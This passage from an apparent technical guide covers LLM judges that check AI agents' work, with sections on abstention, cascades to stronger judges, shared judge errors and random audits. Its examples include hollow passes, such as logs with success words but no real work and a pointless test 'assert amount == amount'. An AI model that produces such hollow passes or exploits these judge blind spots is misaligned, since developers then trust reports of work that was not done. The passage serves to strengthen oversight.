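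Rules for rejecting poorly supported verdicts can also do harm. In the study that checked 293 claims, Pavlíček and colleagues used code to replace such verdicts with "not enough information". Of the 24 verdicts it changed, 10 had been right and only 5 became right. One rule, meant for claims about what somebody had said, itself relied on a surface cue and was wrongly applied to "35% of revenue goes to states" because the code treated "states" as a verb.

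### Let the judge abstain

A judge that must answer "pass" or "fail" has to guess when the log doesn't contain enough information to decide. The developer can let it answer "can't tell" and send those logs elsewhere. To test whether the judge gives that answer when it should, the developer can add a fifth version of each log that keeps the success words but leaves out the line with the count, so that "can't tell" is the right answer.

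Models are not very good at withholding a verdict when the relevant evidence is missing. In the study with prepared evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant passages and left only unrelated ones. The judges and the procedure with quotations still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, though some of those verdicts may have relied on facts the models learned in training.

Larger models don't necessarily abstain better. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found no improvement with size among Llama models. When the evidence was present, Pavlíček and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter judge answered "not enough information" on 151 of the 300 claims, and their 9-billion-parameter judge did so on 93. The larger judge was right somewhat more often when it decided (81% against 75%), but it gave 30 fewer right answers overall.

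Offering a "can't tell" option can change a judge's answers. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to questions that models could otherwise answer, and their accuracy fell. The extra option seems to have caused the drop, whatever its wording. The four-version test should therefore include "can't tell" if the judge will have that option when it is used.

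Whether a model should abstain when unsure depends on how much harm an unnecessary abstention does compared with a wrong answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested models on choosing the right legal precedent from a list that sometimes contained none. Most language models rarely abstained and often chose a wrong precedent. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities without writing text, chose wrongly least often, but it abstained on about a quarter of the questions that did have a right answer. An unnecessary abstention means a lawyer spends some time looking up the precedent, while a wrong citation in a court filing can lead to sanctions.

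### Send doubtful cases to a stronger judge

In a cascade, a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about, and a stronger judge decides the rest. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Jev as the cheap judge and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the stronger one. For each item, the task was to pick the better of two answers. If Jev gave its choice a probability of at least 0.9, that choice was final.

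| Items | Sent to GPT-6 | Accuracy of the cascade | Accuracy of GPT-6 alone | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,340 mostly ordinary pairs | 25% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| 270 harder pairs | 65% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |

Li and colleagues set the threshold before seeing the results. A cascade saves much less if its first judge is weak. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the first judge was so rarely confident that 92% to 100% of items went to the stronger one.

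The costs of mistakes can also determine when to escalate an output to the stronger judge. Suppose that escalating costs *E* and that the stronger judge is always right. The developer should then accept an output if *h* is below *E*/*A*, reject it if *h* is above 1 − *E*/*R*, and escalate it in between. With *A* = 9*R* and *E* = *R*/10, these limits are about 1% and 90%. If the stronger judge makes mistakes, the range for escalation is narrower.

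If the costs are unknown, the developer can choose a threshold that keeps the cascade nearly as accurate as the stronger judge on labelled examples. Li and colleagues found that with about 100 examples, a threshold chosen this way had about a 45% chance of losing more than two percentage points of accuracy. The risk fell to about 5% when they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) used 500 labelled examples to set up cascades with a statistical guarantee of agreement with people.

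Escalating uncertain cases to a stronger judge misses errors when a surface cue makes the weak judge confident. Li and colleagues tested pairs in which one answer was more elaborately written. Among the pairs Jev was confident about, it was wrong on 1.5% when the more elaborate answer was better and 7.9% when it was worse. A judge that gives the empty payments run a 97% probability of "pass" will never send it to a stronger judge.

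The stronger judge may also repeat the mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, collected 84 of Jev's most confident errors and compared them with the verdicts of three language models. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been unrelated. Human raters had disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Cascades that started with Jev and passed doubtful cases to these models were more useful for saving money than for catching mistakes. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, they were at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge.

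### Why disagreement is a poor alarm

Another approach is to use several judges and escalate only when they disagree. This can't catch an error that they all make. In the earlier example, two judges each accept 10% of bad outputs, and with an overlap of 0.5, both accept the same 5.5%. They disagree on another 9%, which would go to a third judge. Even if the third judge is always right, the 5.5% still get through because they are never sent to it.

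Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how common such errors are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of these. A developer who escalated every disagreement would have sent 681 items to a stronger judge and still missed those 29 errors.

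All nine models got another 22 items wrong but disagreed on them, which was possible because each item had two wrong answers. With only "pass" and "fail" to choose from, judges that are all wrong must all give the same answer. The right answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, and the items were often ambiguous, so some of the 29 may not be clear mistakes.

Harder questions with definite answers show the same problem on a smaller scale. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on the wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions. The paper inspects these six and counts four as genuine shared errors. In one, every model gave an energy per mole when the question required it per gram. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

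### Audit accepted work at random

In a random audit, a person or a more thorough test checks a random sample of the accepted outputs. The sample doesn't depend on how confident the judges are, so the audit can find errors that every judge makes with complete confidence.

The sample has to be large if the failure is rare. If 0.5% of accepted outputs have a certain fault, the chance that *n* audited outputs include at least one is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. This reaches 95% at about 600 audits. A developer who audits 5% of accepted outputs must therefore accept about 12,000 before being reasonably sure of seeing the fault once:

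| Share of accepted outputs with the fault | Audits for a 95% chance of seeing it | Accepted outputs at a 5% audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 300 | 6,000 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 60,000 |

After 2,000 accepted outputs, the developer would have audited only 100, with a 39% chance of having seen a fault that affects 0.5% of accepted outputs. By the time the developer finds the fault in an audit, dozens of faulty outputs may be in use. For payments software, it may be better to audit every output at first and a smaller share later.

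Auditing doubtful outputs more often makes better use of the auditors' time. In Li and colleagues' main test, the 31.5% of pairs on which Jev was least confident contained 85% of its errors. The developer must then weight the results, because the groups are audited at different rates. Suppose the judge accepts 1,000 outputs with low confidence and 9,000 with high confidence. An audit of half the low-confidence outputs finds 20 faults, and an audit of 5% of the high-confidence outputs finds 3. The estimated totals are 40 and 60 faults, which together are 1% of all accepted outputs. Dividing the 23 faults by the 950 audits would give 2.4%. The developer can't leave the high-confidence outputs out of the audit, because in this example they contain most of the estimated faults.

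Auditors should look at the tests as well as the log, or they will also miss a pointless test such as `assert amount == amount`. Each hollow pass they find can become a new item in the four-version test. But if the developer adjusts the judge until it rejects these items, only new audits can show whether it has improved on anything else.
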